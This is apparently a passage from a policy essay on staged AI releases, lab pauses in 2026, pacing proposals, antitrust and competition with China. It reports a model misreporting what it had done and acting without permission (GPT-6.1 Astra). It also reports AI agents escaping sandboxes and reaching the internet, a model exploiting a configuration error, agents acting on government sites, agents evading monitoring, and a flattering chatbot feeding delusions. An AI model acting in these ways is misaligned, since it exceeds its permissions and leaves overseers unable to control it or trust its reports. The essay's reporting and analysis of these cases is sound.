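If one harmed person in ten complains, the 1% stage produces a complaint every two days on average, with a 97% chance of at least one in the first week. The firm can then stop after about 35 harms instead of 3,500. But it has to look for these complaints, because three or four are easy to miss among thousands about other things. It helps to decide before the launch which kinds of complaint will stop it.

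Releasing a new version to 1% of users for a week and then to 10% for another week delays its improvements by about 13 days for the average user. When the new version fixes an existing danger, the harm from that delay can outweigh the benefit of a staged release. If the old version causes harm in one session in 5,000, twice the rate of the new one, about 6,600 people would be harmed during those two weeks who would have been safe under an immediate full release. A firm should therefore release new features in stages and urgent fixes quickly.

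Staging also fails when a harm takes longer to appear than a stage lasts. Suppose the same fault causes injuries 60 days after the session. The firm sees nothing wrong in either week and releases the version to everyone on day 14. When the first injury appears on day 60, full release has been running for 46 days, and 23,000 more injuries will follow from sessions that have already taken place. A chatbot whose flattery slowly feeds a delusion would easily pass these stages, as GPT-4o's update did.

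A firm can do better by keeping a small group of users on the old version for several months and comparing them with everyone else. It should assign each person to one version rather than assigning each session separately, since someone who switches between versions is exposed to less of the harm. This comparison would reveal many slow harms, but only after most users have been exposed to them. It would still miss harms that depend on scale. If only 1% of households used the claims agent, an insurer's appeals office would hardly notice its letters.

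### What AI companies held back in 2026

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude but kept testing it instead of releasing it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision to wait probably cost the company billions of dollars, and the race began anyway. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

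In 2026 companies delayed narrower steps:

| Step | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos, February to June | General release | Use by selected organisations |
| OpenAI, two weeks reported in August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller training runs, tests and security work |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Sales of existing models, and attacks on its own defences |
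| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra, and further work on the same base model |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Main training of its next model | Sales and smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic, 14 days after training each frontier model | Using it for research to make models more capable | Using it for safety, alignment and security research |

Mythos was unusually good at hacking, so Anthropic first gave it to defenders such as Mozilla. That choice seems to have persuaded David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser and an opponent of regulation, that models with new and dangerous abilities need a staggered release, according to Dean Ball's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of its lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic has since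 made limited release routine. Its November model is on general sale as Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research must apply for a version called Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI's two-week pause in August followed the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and signs that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. While it slowed training, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its newly secured computer systems first (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). OpenAI said the higher standards had caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the pause ended.

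In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that someone had corrected Brotli's source code in February without knowing that the bug was a security risk, but nobody had released a new version. OpenAI fixed the holes its agents had found and now trains frontier models without live internet access. The pause seems worth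 the 11 days of lost training, since attackers or the company's own models could have used the same holes later.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after launching its predecessor. The new model was more persistent at finishing tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead without permission (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). After the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to let behavioural faults block a release, and it appears to have kept that promise here. OpenAI gave up relatively little by holding back GPT-6.1 because customers could keep using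 GPT-6, though Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 a few days before.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the main training of its next model from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by then. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the six-week delay "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had already moved some of its development and technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and planned to move another 100, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*.

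The financial cost is hard to estimate. At its full rate, the SpaceX contract alone would cost about $4.3 billion over six weeks, but Anthropic can use those chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments. Profil reports that the company expects the smaller experiments to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Investors didn't seem worried, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. However, Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes.

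The six-week delay may do very little to postpone the dangers of advanced AI. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. When one lab delays, most of the effect is lost if other labs carry on and the lab's own researchers keep making progress in smaller experiments. The estimate comes from a forecasting model, and the group isn't neutral, because it wants a much longer pause than Anthropic's. The estimate also covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, so it would leave out other benefits of the delay, such as better security that stopped a thief from stealing the finished model.

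The 14-day wait instead targets the loop in which each model helps build the next. How much it slows a lab depends on how much better each model is than the last, because researchers can still use the old one. If a new model makes research 10% faster, using its predecessor for 14 days loses about 1.3 days of progress. Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would slow research much more. A lab that finished a frontier model every seven weeks and had to wait 90 days would usually do its research with a model two generations old.

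### Checking that a company has slowed down

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company also decides for itself when its security is good enough and which research counts as "safety" during the 14 days. These objections are fair, but Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule did change, because Anthropic also mentioned the delay in its prospectus. The delay hardly affected what Anthropic sells. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares went on sale.

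OpenAI's September pause was just as hard to see from outside. The company announced it around 25 September, when it was nearly half over. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

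A pause can also have commercial causes. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists some cynical explanations for the summer's delays, including runaway spending and a shortage of computing power. OpenAI did run short in September, when heavy use of Astra led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company short of computing power loses less by pausing if it can switch some of the idle chips to its customers. The security repairs are just as useful in that case, but the pause is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would give up for safety when chips are plentiful.

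Outside evaluators could settle some of these doubts. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported in November that the company's AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mainly because AI was helping with the work. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying competitors could use it to speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Fear of rivals therefore affects how much outsiders can inspect, as well as how fast companies work. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found a way for agents at OpenAI to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

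### Slowing down together

In July 2026, employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing this automation. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the letter easier to sign, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

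In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow it down is a good response. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress think tank, are unsure about the timing but favour steps that would have little downside if the fears turned out to be exaggerated. Building the tools to slow down is one such step, though it isn't simple because a limit on pace needs some agreed measure of progress. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers "pacing" to talk of a pause.

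Amodei went further in September and asked the industry to slow down. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he proposed starting with independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordinating among labs in democratic countries, and eventually including China. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Altman also told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui.

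In November Amodei turned these ideas into an outline for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
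- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet set safety standards before making their models more capable.

States could pass stricter rules, and companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm their carelessness caused. The waiting period and the safety standards matter most for a race between labs because they would bind every lab at once.

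Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but doubts that the risk assessments would have any force, because he thinks a company could write a report that met the rules but revealed little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down is not enough and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei opposes a general pause because he believes that authoritarian states might then build such systems first and that companies can build AI safely.

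The White House accord of September 2026 is much weaker than Amodei's outline because it asks for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Mother Jones notes that companies still decide how much access auditors get. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in a post that Mills quotes. The audits could still be a useful beginning, because auditors inside every lab could warn the other labs when one speeds up. The accord would have to let them report on speed as well as safety.

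Mowshowitz reports in his piece on Astra that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body could spread good tests quickly, but its founders would be setting standards that their competitors have to meet.

### Protecting the companies already ahead

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep others out. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win regulations that would favour the company. Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls for pacing was "very suspicious", because Chinese models were then undercutting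 American ones on price. She also thinks the companies' safety worries are real.

Sincere people can propose rules that happen to suit them, so the terms of a rule are a better guide than the motives behind it. A rule that applies only to the most capable models mostly burdens the companies that proposed it. Amodei has repeatedly argued for lighter requirements on small companies that aren't working at the frontier, according to Lawfare. The firm with the claims agent, for example, rents its model rather than training one, so a wait before frontier research would only delay its access to better models. Requiring a licence for every seller of an AI agent would be far worse for the claims firm than for OpenAI, which already has lawyers to handle the requirements.

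A company that is catching up is a harder case, because if it reaches the threshold just as the rules begin, it must pay for safeguards while it is still small, whereas the leaders grew large without them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears that letting the companies write the rules would create a "safety cartel". He would prefer public rules, such as the EU's AI Act, and requirements that make it easier for customers to switch suppliers.

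### Competition law

A joint pause could also be illegal. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument and warned that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would in effect repeal the law. Courts have reason to be wary, because competitors can also slow down together at the public's expense. In 1969 the government accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled without admitting it.

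The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree on. A lab that pauses alone makes no agreement, and companies can usually share testing methods without legal trouble. Agreeing on release dates would be much riskier, and even a public offer to pause if rivals do the same might draw legal scrutiny. The simplest solution is for the government to set the pace. Companies may lawfully ask for such a rule, and once it is law they are obeying it rather than making a deal with each other. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Amodei's outline both take this approach, while Altman's idea of a voluntary joint pause would need more careful legal design.

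### Rivals in other countries

American rules would not bind Chinese labs. Amodei puts China 6 to 12 months behind, so he thinks American companies have time for reasonable precautions. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American progress by its full length, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are just over four months behind, in which case the same wait would use up roughly half to three quarters of the lead. A single wait would actually delay progress by less than its full length, because other research would continue, but every new model would bring another delay.

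However, a lead does little for safety if the leader never uses it to take precautions. Chinese labs also have their own reasons to be careful. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has set up a team to study alignment and prepare for the risks of stronger models, according to Tom's Hardware. One team at one company doesn't show that China would slow down if America did, but it is evidence against the assumption that only American labs care about safety.

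Amodei also proposes restraining China by limiting its access to advanced chips, and Mowshowitz supports the three bills Amodei favours for this. The policy could protect the lead that would let the US slow down without being overtaken, but it also makes the last stage of Amodei's September plan harder. Romero reports that Chinese leaders dismissed the call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut the country out of global rules.

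The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* instead proposes a deal in which the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years, with elaborate checks to stop either from cheating, while businesses continued to spread the AI that already exists. Albergotti, in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, thinks present models could support years of innovation and growth once there are enough data centres to run them. If he is right, the public would lose less from a pause than it seems, because much of the benefit of AI now depends on businesses learning to use it. The frontier labs would lose more, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. Albergotti also compares the plan to a fairy tale, because it requires world leaders to put aside politics and personal interest at the same time.
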